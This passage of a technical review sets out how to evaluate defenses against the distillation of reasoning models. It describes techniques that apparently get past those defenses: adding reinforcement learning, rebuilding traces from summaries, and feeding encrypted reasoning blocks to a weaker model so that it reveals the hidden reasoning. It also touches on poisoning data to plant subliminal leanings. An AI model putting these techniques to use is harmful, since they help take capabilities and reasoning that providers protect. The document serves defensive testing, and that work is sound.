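The rank $r$ limits how complex the correction can be, and the constant $\alpha$ scales the correction. Some matrices in Llama-3.2-3B have 3,072 rows and columns, so full fine-tuning adjusts about 9.4 million numbers in each. LoRA trains about 786,000 numbers (8%) per matrix at rank 128 and about 98,000 (1%) at rank 16. LoRA needs much less memory, so it suits an attacker with one graphics card, though a large company can afford either method.

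The table compares the fine-tuning settings in five studies. The last column is calculated from the batch size and the number of training examples, using GSM8K for studies with several datasets.

| Study | Method | Learning rate | Batch size | Epochs | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savani and colleagues | LoRA, rank 128 | 0.0005 | 32 | 4 | about 650 |
| Allouah and colleagues | LoRA, rank 128 | 0.0005 | 24 | 3 | about 650 |
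| Jiang | LoRA, rank 16 | 0.0002 | 16 | 3 | about 1,900 |
| *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* | LoRA, rank 128 | 0.0001 | 8 | 1 | about 930 |
| Javaheri and colleagues | Apparently full | 0.00001 | 16 per device | 1 | 500 at most |

Javaheri and colleagues don't mention using LoRA, and their low learning rate is typical of full fine-tuning. The number of epochs alone is a poor measure of how much a student trained, because the students in the first two rows trained for different numbers of epochs but almost the same number of updates.

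No published study appears to have measured how a defense's effect on a student's ability depends on the LoRA rank, the learning rate, the number of epochs, or the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Javaheri and colleagues varied the number of epochs, but on undefended text. Their Qwen2.5-0.5B student scored 47.4% on GSM8K after one epoch and between 45.5% and 46.3% after two, three or five. Extra epochs might matter more on defended text, because they give the student more chances to memorize stray words and wrong steps.

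*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* comes closest to testing the effect of the fine-tuning method, but it measures how well a mark can be detected in the student, not how capable the student is. The researchers trained students on the same GSM8K traces with LoRA, with full fine-tuning for one or three epochs, and with two versions of QLoRA, which stores the frozen weights at lower precision. Their mark was easier to detect than an older watermark in every alternative setting. When the detector saw only the student's text, the older watermark's average p-value ranged from about 0.18 to 0.76 across training methods, but the uncertainty was too large to rank the methods.

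Research on hidden signals gives a more specific reason to test both LoRA and full fine-tuning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained students on text poisoned to give them a hidden leaning toward a target, such as the UK or Catholicism. LoRA students picked up the leaning strongly over a range of learning rates, while fully fine-tuned students picked it up only weakly at every rate tried. If some of the harm from ADS works through similarly subtle signals, tests with LoRA will overstate the harm to an attacker who uses full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning probably doesn't remove all the harm, though, since ADS also lowered the scores of the apparently fully fine-tuned students in Javaheri and colleagues' experiments.

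Training methods can be compared fairly only if each is tuned separately. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained a model to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, with 15 random seeds per method. At learning rates chosen in advance, full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%. Both methods did best at a quarter of those rates, where LoRA scored 3.4 points higher and full fine-tuning only 0.2 points higher. The original choice of learning rates could therefore account for LoRA's entire deficit.

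To test a defense, a tester could store one set of defended traces and one set of undefended traces, then train students on each set with LoRA at rank 16, LoRA at rank 128 and full fine-tuning, trying three learning rates for each method. This takes 18 runs with one seed. The tester should use held-out problems to choose the best learning rate for each combination of method and trace set, as an attacker would. Repeating these six best runs with two more seeds adds 12 runs.

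### How reinforcement learning changes a student

Reinforcement learning for mathematics requires questions with known answers, but no worked solutions. Javaheri and colleagues use a common method called GRPO. The student writes a group of answers to each question, and a program gives answer $i$ a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

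$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

If only one answer in a group of eight is right, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.6, and each wrong one gets about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from the question.

Distillation can help reinforcement learning by making some attempts succeed. Suppose a student has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. Fewer than 1% of its groups of eight attempts will contain a right answer. If distillation raises the chance to 5%, about a third of the groups will contain one, and reinforcement learning can make that solution more common.

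Researchers measure this potential with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a question is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a student solves a question with probability $p$ on each attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k,$$

and the score for a test is the average over its questions. Two students can have the same pass@1 and very different pass@k. A student that always solves half the questions and never solves the others scores 50% however many attempts it gets. A student with a 50% chance on every question also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@10 is 99.9%.

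Javaheri and colleagues sampled 256 answers per question to estimate pass@k for values of $k$ up to 128. Reinforcement learning improved pass@1 more than distillation did, but distillation improved pass@k more at high $k$. Using both gave the highest pass@1. For the students they trained in all three ways, the table shows average accuracy over GSM8K, MATH-500 and Minerva Math, a test of similar difficulty to MATH-500.

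| Student | Untrained (%) | Distillation (%) | Reinforcement learning (%) | Both (%) | Gain from adding distillation, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 | 6.8 |

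The last column matters most for testing a defense. Once an attacker uses reinforcement learning, the teacher's text adds about 6 or 7 points for the Llama and Gemma students, but at most about 1 point for the Qwen students.

### Why distillation and reinforcement learning complement each other

Javaheri and colleagues explain the difference by what each method penalizes. Write $p_T$ for the teacher's distribution over answers and $p_S$ for the student's. Fine-tuning on sampled text minimizes, on average, the KL divergence

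$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_y p_T(y) \log \frac{p_T(y)}{p_S(y)}.$$

This becomes very large if the teacher often writes something to which the student assigns almost no probability. The student therefore has to spread its probability over everything the teacher writes, and some of that probability ends up on wrong answers.

Reinforcement learning with an added term that encourages variety minimizes the divergence in the opposite direction, $D_{\text{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, p^*)$, where $p^*$ is an ideal teacher that strongly favors right answers. A student can keep this divergence low by concentrating on a few correct solutions and ignoring the rest. It becomes more reliable, but may never find solutions that it rarely tried before. The researchers prove both mathematical relationships but say that using them to explain pass@k is speculative.

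If the explanation is right, a defense will still work after reinforcement learning only if it keeps the student from finding correct solutions at all. A defense that lowers pass@1 but not pass@k makes the student less reliable, and reinforcement learning is good at fixing that. Nobody appears to have published pass@k results for students trained on defended text, although measuring it requires no further training.

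Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a bad habit that sometimes produces correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often answers by writing Python code and making up the output. It reached 79.3% with reinforcement learning, which strengthened this habit, and 84.7% with distillation, which replaced it with ordinary working. No other student in the study did better with distillation than with reinforcement learning.

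A defense might exploit the same effect by teaching a habit that reinforcement learning then preserves. For example, trace rewriting can teach a student to answer without working through the problem. If short answers are right often enough on easy questions, further training could reinforce them. Nobody has tested trace rewriting, DOGe, PoE, TARS or style steering in this way, and the results for ADS may not carry over to them.

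### Two tests of ADS with opposite results

In Javaheri and colleagues' main test of ADS, a Qwen2.5-0.5B student learned from a 1.5B teacher that had been trained with reinforcement learning (RL). The three defense strengths lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. The researchers repeated the two milder settings with a Llama-3.2-3B student and a 7B teacher. Both experiments used a Qwen2.5-3B proxy. The scores below are averages over the same three mathematics tests as before.

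| Text the student trained on | Qwen, before RL (%) | Qwen, after RL (%) | Llama, before RL (%) | Llama, after RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 40.3 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Undefended | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| ADS, teacher loses 10% | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| ADS, teacher loses 30% | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| ADS, teacher loses 86% | 13.1 | 34.3 | – | – |

Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen students trained under the two milder ADS settings scored 3.1 and 7.3 points below the student of the undefended teacher. After reinforcement learning, both scored slightly higher than that student. The gap remained only at the highest strength, where the teacher was nearly useless. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that ADS can look effective after distillation but fail once the student is also trained with reinforcement learning.

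The first row weakens that conclusion. With reinforcement learning alone, the Qwen student reached 40.3%, only 0.3 points less than with both undefended distillation and reinforcement learning. Its score was nearly the same whether it had learned from good text, moderately damaged text or none. The experiment shows that the harm from mild ADS doesn't last, but it can't show that the attacker still benefited from the teacher, because even undefended distillation added almost nothing. In the earlier comparison, a nearly identical undefended setup reached 41.6% instead of 40.6%, so ordinary variation between experiments may be larger than the 0.3-point gain.

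The individual tests are a little more informative than the average. On Minerva Math, undefended distillation raised the final score from 36.9% to 39.4%, and the students at the two milder ADS settings reached 39.3% and 39.2%. Those students kept more than 90% of a small gain, which is the paper's best evidence that reinforcement learning undid ADS. But on GSM8K, undefended distillation lowered the final score from 48.5% to 45.6%, nearly canceling the gains on the other tests when the scores are averaged.

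The teacher's text helped the Llama student more, and the defense remained effective. Undefended distillation followed by reinforcement learning scored 3.6 points higher than reinforcement learning alone. After reinforcement learning, the two ADS students trailed the undefended one by 5.6 and 6.5 points, up from 1.4 and 4.5 points before it.

The Llama students' final scores under ADS were also lower than with reinforcement learning alone, but that comparison is less certain. The 24.3% score for reinforcement learning alone appears to be reused from an earlier experiment, because the results match on all three tests. That experiment used easier training questions than the distilled students had. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between defended and undefended students.

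Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the Llama students may have had a worse teacher. A temperature-matched student would test this, but they didn't train one.

The difficulty of the training questions may partly explain the opposite results. The Llama students trained on the harder of two question sets, where a weak student often gets every attempt in a group wrong. A small loss of ability would then leave the student fewer questions to learn from, so an early disadvantage could grow. On easier questions, most groups contain some right answers, so a damaged student has more chances to catch up. A tester could check this by training the same defended student on both sets.

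### Training on traces rebuilt from summaries

Javaheri and colleagues also tested the summaries that providers return instead of full traces. They first used an open 14B teacher so they could compare traces rebuilt from summaries with the real ones. The table shows the scores of the student, Llama-3.2-3B, over two rounds of training. The harder tests are MATH-500 and Minerva Math.

| Training completed | GSM8K, full traces (%) | GSM8K, rebuilt traces (%) | Harder tests, full traces (%) | Harder tests, rebuilt traces (%) |
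|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 33.4 | 24.0 | 13.1 | 10.4 |
| Then reinforcement learning | 48.7 | 36.7 | 21.5 | 21.8 |
| Then distillation again | 41.2 | 32.3 | 17.0 | 14.1 |
| Then reinforcement learning again | 48.4 | 49.0 | 24.3 | 22.1 |

On the harder tests, students trained on rebuilt traces did clearly worse than those trained on full traces after distillation, but just as well after one round of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone gave 16.1% on these tests, so both kinds of trace added more than 5 points. Unlike the ADS experiment on Qwen, this one showed a real gain from training on traces, and the summaries did not prevent it.

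The results differ on GSM8K, where the student with rebuilt traces scored 36.7% after the first round, below both the student with full traces and the 40.7% from reinforcement learning alone. It caught up in the second round, but by then a gap of about 2 points had opened on the harder tests. Summaries may therefore still leave out something that matters over longer training. Javaheri and colleagues focus on the harder tests because attackers are more likely to want help with problems that their own model can't solve.

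Two controls show where the benefit came from. In the rewriter-only control, a student trained on solutions that the rebuilding model wrote without the summaries. After reinforcement learning, this student did no better than one that had skipped distillation, so the summaries supplied the useful information. In the other control, a student trained directly on the summaries improved after distillation but lost the advantage after reinforcement learning. A score taken before reinforcement learning can therefore make a defense look too weak as well as too strong.

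The second control may help explain why OpenAI found exact traces more useful than summaries even after a little reinforcement learning. OpenAI used the summaries unmodified, but an attacker can process them further.

The researchers repeated the experiment with summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For Claude and GPT, they could compare the results with those from full traces, and the students again performed similarly after reinforcement learning. With full traces, the Claude student averaged 29.1% and the GPT student 28.8%, compared with 24.3% for reinforcement learning alone. The GPT and Gemini students did somewhat worse on GSM8K with rebuilt traces, while the Claude student did better than with full traces.

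Reinforcement learning also narrowed a gap caused by prompt format rather than by a defense. Changing the format of the training prompts raised the average score of the student trained on full GPT traces from 13.7% to 19.9% after distillation. After reinforcement learning, the two versions scored 26.8% and 28.8%. Reinforcement learning may similarly reduce some of the damage from a defense, if the defense affects how a student presents its reasoning more than which problems it can solve.

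### What small mathematics experiments leave open

The two-stage experiments used students with at most 3 billion weights, because the researchers lacked the computing power for larger ones. Reinforcement learning also beat distillation on larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B, where it scored 64.7% against 36.6%. But the researchers did not combine the two methods on any student that large, so they did not directly measure what a teacher's text adds at that size. The tables give a single score for each student, without error ranges.

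Earlier research also found that Qwen models can improve during reinforcement learning even when the rewards are flawed, so a Qwen student's higher score doesn't prove that training taught it to reason better. The control with reinforcement learning alone solves part of this problem, because subtracting the undistilled student's score removes any improvement that a flawed reward gives every student. But subtraction can't reveal a difference between students that finish at the same level. In the experiments with summaries, Qwen2.5 students did so with full traces, rebuilt traces or no distillation.

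Javaheri and colleagues also tried Gemma 2B and Falcon3-3B in the summary experiments, but both performed too poorly before reinforcement learning. Their positive result for summaries therefore comes from one student model, Llama-3.2-3B, although it holds across several teachers.

Reinforcement learning also works best when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics. When a person or another model has to grade them, grading errors will limit how well training can repair a damaged student.

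Attackers may also get those grades from the provider. Javaheri and colleagues cite reports of attackers using a commercial model to grade their own model's answers during reinforcement learning. A defense that alters reasoning but preserves final answers would leave most of these grades unchanged. This attack never trains the student on the teacher's text, so a test that covers only distillation will miss it.

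### Adding a second stage to a test

A tester should train at least three students with reinforcement learning: one distilled on defended text, one distilled on undefended text and one that skipped distillation. A temperature-matched student can be added as a fourth. Training all four with three random seeds each takes 12 reinforcement learning runs.

The students need the same questions, number of updates, number of answers per question and limit on answer length. They can still use different amounts of compute, because a student that learned to give long-winded answers will generate more tokens at each step. The tester should also record tokens and computing time, and compare the students at equal compute if these differ much. The undistilled student could also get extra updates that use as much compute as the others used for distillation, since an attacker who skips distillation can use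 that compute for more updates.

Before running the full set, the tester should compare one undefended student with one undistilled student to check that distillation still adds a clear gain after reinforcement learning. Llama-3.2-3B with a 14B teacher is a better starting point than a small Qwen student, because distillation added 6.2 points for that pair. Measuring pass@k before the second stage is also worthwhile, since it may show whether the defended student can still find solutions that reinforcement learning could make more common.

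The share of the gain retained, $G$, is calculated as before, but with all three scores taken after reinforcement learning. In the Llama test of ADS, the student at the mildest setting kept 78% of the gain before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, $G$ was −56%, although the mismatched control makes that figure unreliable. A provider that looked only at results from before reinforcement learning would underestimate the defense on this student and could overestimate it in the Qwen test.

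The tester should also save each student at regular intervals during reinforcement learning. Suppose an undefended student reaches 50% accuracy after 40 updates and a defended student needs 80. Even if their final scores match, the defense has doubled the number of updates needed to reach 50%. This hardly matters for a small model, but reinforcement learning on a very large one is expensive enough that the delay could be worth more to the provider than lowering the student's final accuracy by a point or two.

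## Combining the tests into a protocol and reporting the result

A provider can't decide whether to deploy a defense from separate experiments on student models, cleaning scripts and training stages, because an attacker can change all of these at once. In 2026, three research groups proposed stricter ways to test a defense. Their proposals work well together because each covers something the other two mostly ignore.

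### Three proposals for a stricter test

Libon and colleagues want every claim about a defense to specify the attacker as a triple $(Q, D, P)$. $Q$ is the query budget, $D$ is the data budget, and $P$ is the interface profile, a description of how the attacker can interact with the model. The profile has three parts:

- **What the caller can send:** the prompt, and possibly a system prompt, sampling settings such as temperature, earlier turns of a conversation, or a prefill.
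- **What the provider does to the reply:** safety and copyright filters, length limits, and summaries of the reasoning.
- **What comes back:** the text, and possibly token probabilities or intermediate tool calls.

In their test of ADS, prefilling a single word was enough to reverse the verdict on the defense.

A tester can easily leave a type of output out of the profile. Some interfaces, for example, return the model's hidden reasoning in encrypted form along with the answer, and a tester who lists only plain text would miss it. According to Javaheri and colleagues, Panfilov and colleagues found that an attacker can feed this encrypted block to a weaker model from the same family, which then outputs the reasoning word for word. Javaheri's group used a variant of the attack to collect full traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini.

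Libon and colleagues offer three rules for choosing the triple. The budgets should reflect what an attacker would spend, given its next-best alternative, such as training a comparable model from scratch. The interface profile should match the product that will use the defense, and the provider should repeat the test whenever the interface changes. Researchers who propose a defense should also report results for several triples. Libon and colleagues varied only the query budget and prefill in their own experiments. They didn't test an attacker with fewer calls than prompts, or ADS behind an interface that also summarizes or filters replies.

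The triple omits the student, its training and any data from other sources, because Libon's group treats everything on the attacker's own machines as free and unlimited. The only thing their test measures on the provider's side is the teacher's accuracy.

Allouah and colleagues want researchers to report three results together: how much an adaptive student learns, how much the defense slows down generation, and how good the released traces are. The slowdown can matter as much as the student's learning. On MATH, adaptive students ended up with nearly the same accuracy under ADS and PoE, but ADS made generation take 3.85 times as long and PoE 2.33 times as long.

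Their attacker can only reweight traces, so they describe the measured leakage as a lower bound, since any attacker with more options could also reweight traces.

Javaheri and colleagues add one stage of reinforcement learning after distillation. One stage may be too few, because DeepSeek's published account of R1 describes three cycles of distillation and reinforcement learning. When Javaheri and colleagues test ADS, their attacker also doesn't clean or reweight the text, and they don't report generation time or trace quality.

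| Proposal | Attacker's choices it covers | Costs to the provider it measures | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets and interface profile | Calls, prompts, prefill, cleaning | Teacher accuracy | Student model, later training, trace quality, generation time |
| Joint report | Weight of each trace | Teacher accuracy, generation time, trace quality | Retries, rewriting, interface, later training |
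| Added training stage | Reinforcement learning; rewriting of summaries | Teacher accuracy | Retries, reweighting, trace quality, generation time |

None of the three groups tested a mixture of defended and undefended teachers, or compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on defended text.

### How Anthropic tests its own defense

Anthropic tests its defenses on tasks much closer to those in real campaigns. Section 5.1.1 of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers distillation, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, describes the method. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects at least about 10,000 transcripts and training on them clearly improves a model on agentic tests of coding, offensive cybersecurity or biology. In these tests, the model works through a task in many steps, often using tools.

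Anthropic tested two defenses. One summarizes the model's reasoning. The other shortens connector text, the visible commentary the model writes between tool calls. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, replaces each piece of connector text between 50 and 500 tokens long with a shorter paraphrase. Anthropic then fine-tuned base models, the students, on transcripts from its production systems. With the defenses, the students gained clearly less on coding and cybersecurity, but the results for biology were mixed.

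Unlike the academic tests, this one has the advantage of using transcripts from a deployed product and tasks that attackers are known to want. But Javaheri and colleagues say that Anthropic, like everyone else, measured its students without any later reinforcement learning, the stage that made their own attack on summarized reasoning succeed. They tested that attack only on mathematics, so the result may not carry over to connector text, although they expect it to. According to the commentary, Anthropic calls the defenses "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

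The blogger thezvi supports the defenses in *Anthropic Risk Report* but notes that users who want to see what the model is doing get only an impoverished version of the connector text.

In October, Anthropic reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by 90 to 99 percent (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes the reduction as a 10- to 100-fold drop in reasoning tokens extracted.

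A cut in volume doesn't show how much a student can learn from the exchanges that remain. Anthropic had reported more than 16 million exchanges in February. If the same cut applied to those, between 160,000 and 1.6 million would remain, at least 16 times the 10,000 transcripts Anthropic uses to define a successful attack. This comparison is rough, because a drop in reasoning tokens may not mean an equal drop in exchanges. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects, so some of the decline could come from attackers getting better at avoiding detection.

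### A procedure in six steps

1. **Specify the attacker.** Set the query budget, data budget, interface profile and a limit on computing power. For tasks with checkable answers, the matched-utility budget is a reasonable number of calls. The number of prompts is harder to make realistic, since the campaigns that Anthropic reported were about 3,000 times as large as a GSM8K experiment. A tester can at least run the reference recipe with half the prompts and then all of them, to see whether the share of the gain retained grows with the amount of data.
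2. **Match the teachers.** Choose three defense strengths by their cost to customers, such as a relative loss in teacher accuracy of 2%, 5% and 10%. If the defense leaves accuracy unchanged, use trace quality instead. Researchers disagree about how much loss a provider would accept, so give a reason for the highest setting.
3. **Run the reference recipe.** Use the published settings and check that the result is close to the published one. If it isn't, find out why before going on, because a bug in the defense's code can look like a successful attack.
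4. **Change one factor at a time.** Keep everything else as it is in the reference recipe, and train the control students again wherever the change affects them.
5. **Combine the strongest changes.** Add any other combination that there is a specific reason to expect will work.
6. **Repeat the worst case and report it.** Train the most successful recipe again with new random seeds, and give its result next to that of the reference recipe.

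The tester also needs four separate sets of questions beyond those used for training. The provider uses the first to compute its harm estimates, and the attacker uses the second as trusted examples for reweighting. The tester uses the third to choose between recipes and the fourth for the final scores. Splitting Allouah and colleagues' held-out GSM8K prompts equally among the first three sets gives about 750 prompts for each.

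### Counting the training runs

Consider a plan with four factors:

- **Family:** Llama or Qwen.
- **Size:** about 3 billion or 8 billion weights.
- **Treatment of the data:** text as it came, repetition deletion, reweighting, or rewriting by another model.
- **Training method:** LoRA, full fine-tuning, or LoRA followed by reinforcement learning.

There are 2 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 48 possible recipes. With three defense strengths and three random seeds, testing all of them takes 48 × 3 × 3 = 432 training runs on defended text.

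Changing one factor at a time requires far fewer runs than testing every combination. The tester starts with the reference recipe, which might be a 3B Llama student trained with LoRA on the unmodified text. The alternatives are one other model family, one other size, three other treatments of the text and two other training methods. That makes 1 + 1 + 1 + 3 + 2 = 8 recipes, or 72 runs on defended text at nine runs per recipe.

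Both plans also need controls. Undefended text has no defense strength to vary, so each recipe needs only three undefended runs, one per seed. The control without the teacher's text usually needs no training, because it is the student's score before training. Only reweighting, rewriting and reinforcement learning need a trained version of this control, which adds one run per seed for each.

| Plan | Recipes | Defended runs | Undefended runs | Runs without the teacher's text | Total |
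|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 48 | 432 | 144 | 84 | 660 |
| One factor at a time | 8 | 72 | 24 | 9 | 105 |

The difference in compute is probably larger than it looks from the totals, because reinforcement learning uses so much compute. The full plan has 144 defended runs with reinforcement learning, and half of them use an 8B student. The short plan has nine such runs, all with a 3B student.

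Both plans need the same amount of teacher text, with three defended sets and one undefended set. Generating these four sets anew for each of the three seeds, for 12 sets in total, is worthwhile because it shows how much a score depends on which replies the teacher happened to produce.

Adding factors widens the gap between the full and short plans. If the attacker can also choose whether to retry wrong answers and whether to add text from a second teacher, the full plan grows to 192 recipes and the short one to 10. A tester who can't run even the short plan should reduce the number of defense strengths before the number of seeds. Three seeds at one strength are still enough to tell which changes help the attacker, but with one seed at each of three strengths, a difference of a few points could be chance.

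### What the short plan can miss

Testing one change at a time works well if the effects of the changes simply add up. Write $L_0$ for the student's score with the reference recipe, $L_a$ and $L_b$ for its scores after two separate changes, and $L_{ab}$ for its score after both. The interaction between the changes is

$$I = L_{ab} - L_a - L_b + L_0.$$

The interaction $I$ is zero if the effects are additive. It is likely to be negative if two treatments repair the same damage. For example, repetition deletion and reweighting both reduce the influence of loops, so using both may help little more than using one. A positive interaction is more dangerous to a provider, because the attacker gains more than the separate tests predict.

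The summary experiments by Javaheri and colleagues show how this can happen. Rewriting and reinforcement learning each did little to weaken the defense when used separately, but together they undid most of its effect on the harder tests.

The effect of a change can also depend on the student. In the same paper's tests of ADS, reinforcement learning let the Qwen student catch up but not the Llama student. A tester who used Llama as the reference student would try reinforcement learning only on that model, and would conclude that reinforcement learning makes the defense stronger.

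The fifth step of the procedure is meant to catch such cases. The tester takes the best student, the best data treatment and the best training method from the short plan, and combines them in each of the three possible pairs and all together. The ranking alone would not have led anyone to combine rewriting with reinforcement learning, so the tester should also add at least one pair that has a plausible mechanism for working well together. For example, a rewriter restores missing steps imperfectly, which can leave the student unreliable, and reinforcement learning makes an unreliable student more reliable.

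Each of these five combinations takes at most 15 runs: nine on defended text, three on undefended text and three without the teacher's text. This brings the total to at most 180 runs, just over a quarter of the full plan. The smaller plan will miss some interactions, especially those involving a change that looked harmless by itself and that nobody had reason to suspect.

### Why the highest score is too high

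The highest score among the tested recipes, if reported as the worst case, tends to overstate what that recipe can do. Every measured score depends partly on luck in the random seed, the teacher's replies and the choice of test questions, and the top-scoring recipe is likely to have been lucky as well as good.

The size of the error is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose that $n$ recipes are all equally good, with a true score of $\mu$, and that each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected value of the highest measured score is

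$$\mathbb{E}[\text{highest score}] = \mu + c_n\,\sigma,$$

where $c_n$ is about 1.42 for 8 recipes and about 2.23 for 48.

For the adaptive student under ADS on GSM8K, Allouah and colleagues report a standard error of about 1.5 points over three seeds. With that much noise, the highest-scoring of 8 equally good recipes would look about 2 points better than it is, and the highest-scoring of 48 more than 3 points better. ADS lowered the adaptive student's score by only 5.2 points, so the error from choosing among 48 recipes could alone hide more than half of the remaining protection. On MATH, one of their standard errors was 2.9 points. The highest of 48 scores with that much noise would be about 6.4 points too high, which is slightly more than ADS or PoE lowered even a passive student's score.

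The bias is smaller if one recipe is clearly better than the rest, because luck then has less influence on which one scores highest. The bias can also run in the other direction, since a provider that tries many defense strengths and reports the one with the lowest student score will make its defense look better than it is.

The remedy is to choose the recipe with one set of measurements and report its score from another. The tester ranks the recipes on the validation questions, trains the winner again with new seeds and scores the new students on the test questions. The new seeds are needed because a student that did well through a lucky training run will also do well on new questions, even though the recipe doesn't usually produce such a good student.

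An attacker can exploit lucky runs by training several students and keeping the best. A tester who wants to include this should make it part of the recipe and count the extra training runs in the recipe's compute. The tester would pick the student that scores best on the validation questions and report that student's score on the test questions.

Five new seeds are reasonable for the final measurement at the defense strength the provider plans to use. The reference recipe then needs 10 runs, five on defended text and five on undefended text. The worst recipe needs up to 15, because it may also need five control runs without the teacher's text. The whole procedure takes at most 205 runs.

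It also matters what the tester means by the worst recipe. An attacker wants the highest score, not the largest share of the gain retained, and would choose the best available recipe whether or not it had the teacher's text. For one student model, the share that matters to such an attacker is

$$G^{*}(D) = \frac{\max_r L(D, r) - \max_r L_0(r)}{\max_r L(\varnothing, r) - \max_r L_0(r)},$$

where $L_0(r)$ is again the score with recipe $r$ and none of the teacher's text. The three maxima can come from different recipes. The formula should not combine scores from different student models, because a larger student may score higher simply because it knew more to begin with.

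### Worst-case success or added cost

Researchers disagree about what a defense has to achieve. Some apply a stricter standard, under which a defense fails if any affordable recipe recovers most of the gain from distillation. Others count it as a success if it makes distillation more expensive, even if a determined attacker can still recover all of the gain.

Libon and colleagues argue for the stricter standard because a defense that is wrongly believed to work can be worse than none. Policymakers and lawyers may rely on it, and companies may stop investing in better ones. Many countermeasures also cost very little. Once someone has written a cleaning script, any attacker can use it to process millions of replies for almost nothing.

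Some protections do meet the stricter standard. If a model refuses to answer, an attacker has no text to clean, reweight or rewrite. Javaheri and colleagues cite a report that Claude Fable 5's refusals in cybersecurity blocked a rival's attempt to distill those skills. But legitimate security researchers don't get an answer either, which a provider may accept for one dangerous subject but not for mathematics or programming in general.

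A defense's effect on the attacker's costs is worth measuring because few security measures stop every attacker. Ngo and Chattopadhyay defend style steering as a cheap deterrent for this reason. Despite the title of their paper, Javaheri et al. say that summaries may still be useful because they force the attacker to do extra work. But they also point out that rebuilding traces from summaries is cheap compared with the reinforcement learning that follows. An extra step that doubles the cost of preparing the data may therefore add very little to the attacker's total cost.

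Defenses that make distillation more expensive can also push attackers toward other methods. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* relays the company's concern that such defenses make stealing a model's weights more attractive. A provider that reports only the added cost of distillation would miss this effect.

The same measurements can serve both standards if the tester records the cost of every recipe. Let $F_D(c)$ be the highest score that an attacker can reach under defense $D$ by spending at most $c$:

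$$F_D(c) = \max_{r:\ \text{cost}(r) \le c} L(D, r).$$

The invented figures below compare this score with and without a defense.

| Attacker's spending (all figures invented) | Best score, undefended | Best score, defended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 60% | 48% | 12 |
| $2,000 | 66% | 60% | 6 |
| $4,000 | 70% | 66% | 4 |
| $8,000 | 71% | 70% | 1 |

An attacker with $8,000 loses only one point, so the defense fails by the stricter standard. But reaching 60%, 66% or 70% costs twice as much with the defense as without it. A provider needs both results to decide whether the defense is worth using. It may be if most attackers have only $1,000, but it will do little against a large company that will spend as much as it needs to.

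A single figure in dollars can hide important differences between the attacker's costs, so the tester should also report them separately:

- **One-off costs**, such as writing a cleaning script, become negligible in a large campaign.
- **Computing costs**, such as rewriting, grow with the amount of text but are outside the provider's control.
- **Extra calls** also grow with the amount of text, and each one gives the provider another chance to detect the attacker.

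Extra calls are the only one of these that a provider can restrict with rate limits and account bans. Libon and colleagues suggest representing such measures as a smaller query budget. For example, a tester could run the same recipes with two budgets to find out whether ADS and rate limits work better together than separately. The limit has to apply to the whole campaign rather than to each account. The campaigns Anthropic reported in February averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a generous limit on each account would hardly have slowed them.

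The standard of evidence should match the provider's claim. A provider that says its defense prevents distillation has to show that a student trained with the best recipe gains little from the defended text. If it says only that the defense raises the cost of distillation, it should state by how much, for which attacker, and how the increase compares with the attacker's total spending.

### A template for the results

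One table can hold the main results for one student at one defense strength. The text above the table should give:

- **The defense:** its name, strength and proxy, and the full setup behind the strength setting.
- **The cost to customers:** the teacher's accuracy, generation time and average trace rating, each with and without the defense, and the share of replies without a final answer.
- **The attacker:** the query budget, the data budget, the interface profile and the limit on computing power.
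- **The measurement:** the student, the test, the number of seeds, and how many recipes the tester tried before choosing the worst.

In the template below, extra compute is what the defense adds to the same training on undefended text. Reinforcement learning doesn't count as extra, because an attacker would use it anyway. Rewriting adds 30% to the compute for fine-tuning alone, but only 5% to the compute for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together. The figures after ± are standard errors.

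| Recipe (all figures invented) | Extra calls | Extra computing | No teacher text (%) | Undefended text (%) | Defended text (%) | Share of gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference recipe | 0 | 0 | 30 | 60 | 42 ± 1 | 0.40 |
| Repetition deletion | 0 | Under 1% | 30 | 60 | 48 ± 1 | 0.60 |
| One retry for each wrong answer | 20% | 0 | 30 | 60 | 47 ± 1 | 0.57 |
| Rewriting | 0 | 30% | 32 | 60 | 46 ± 1 | 0.50 |
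| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0 | 46 | 64 | 55 ± 2 | 0.50 |
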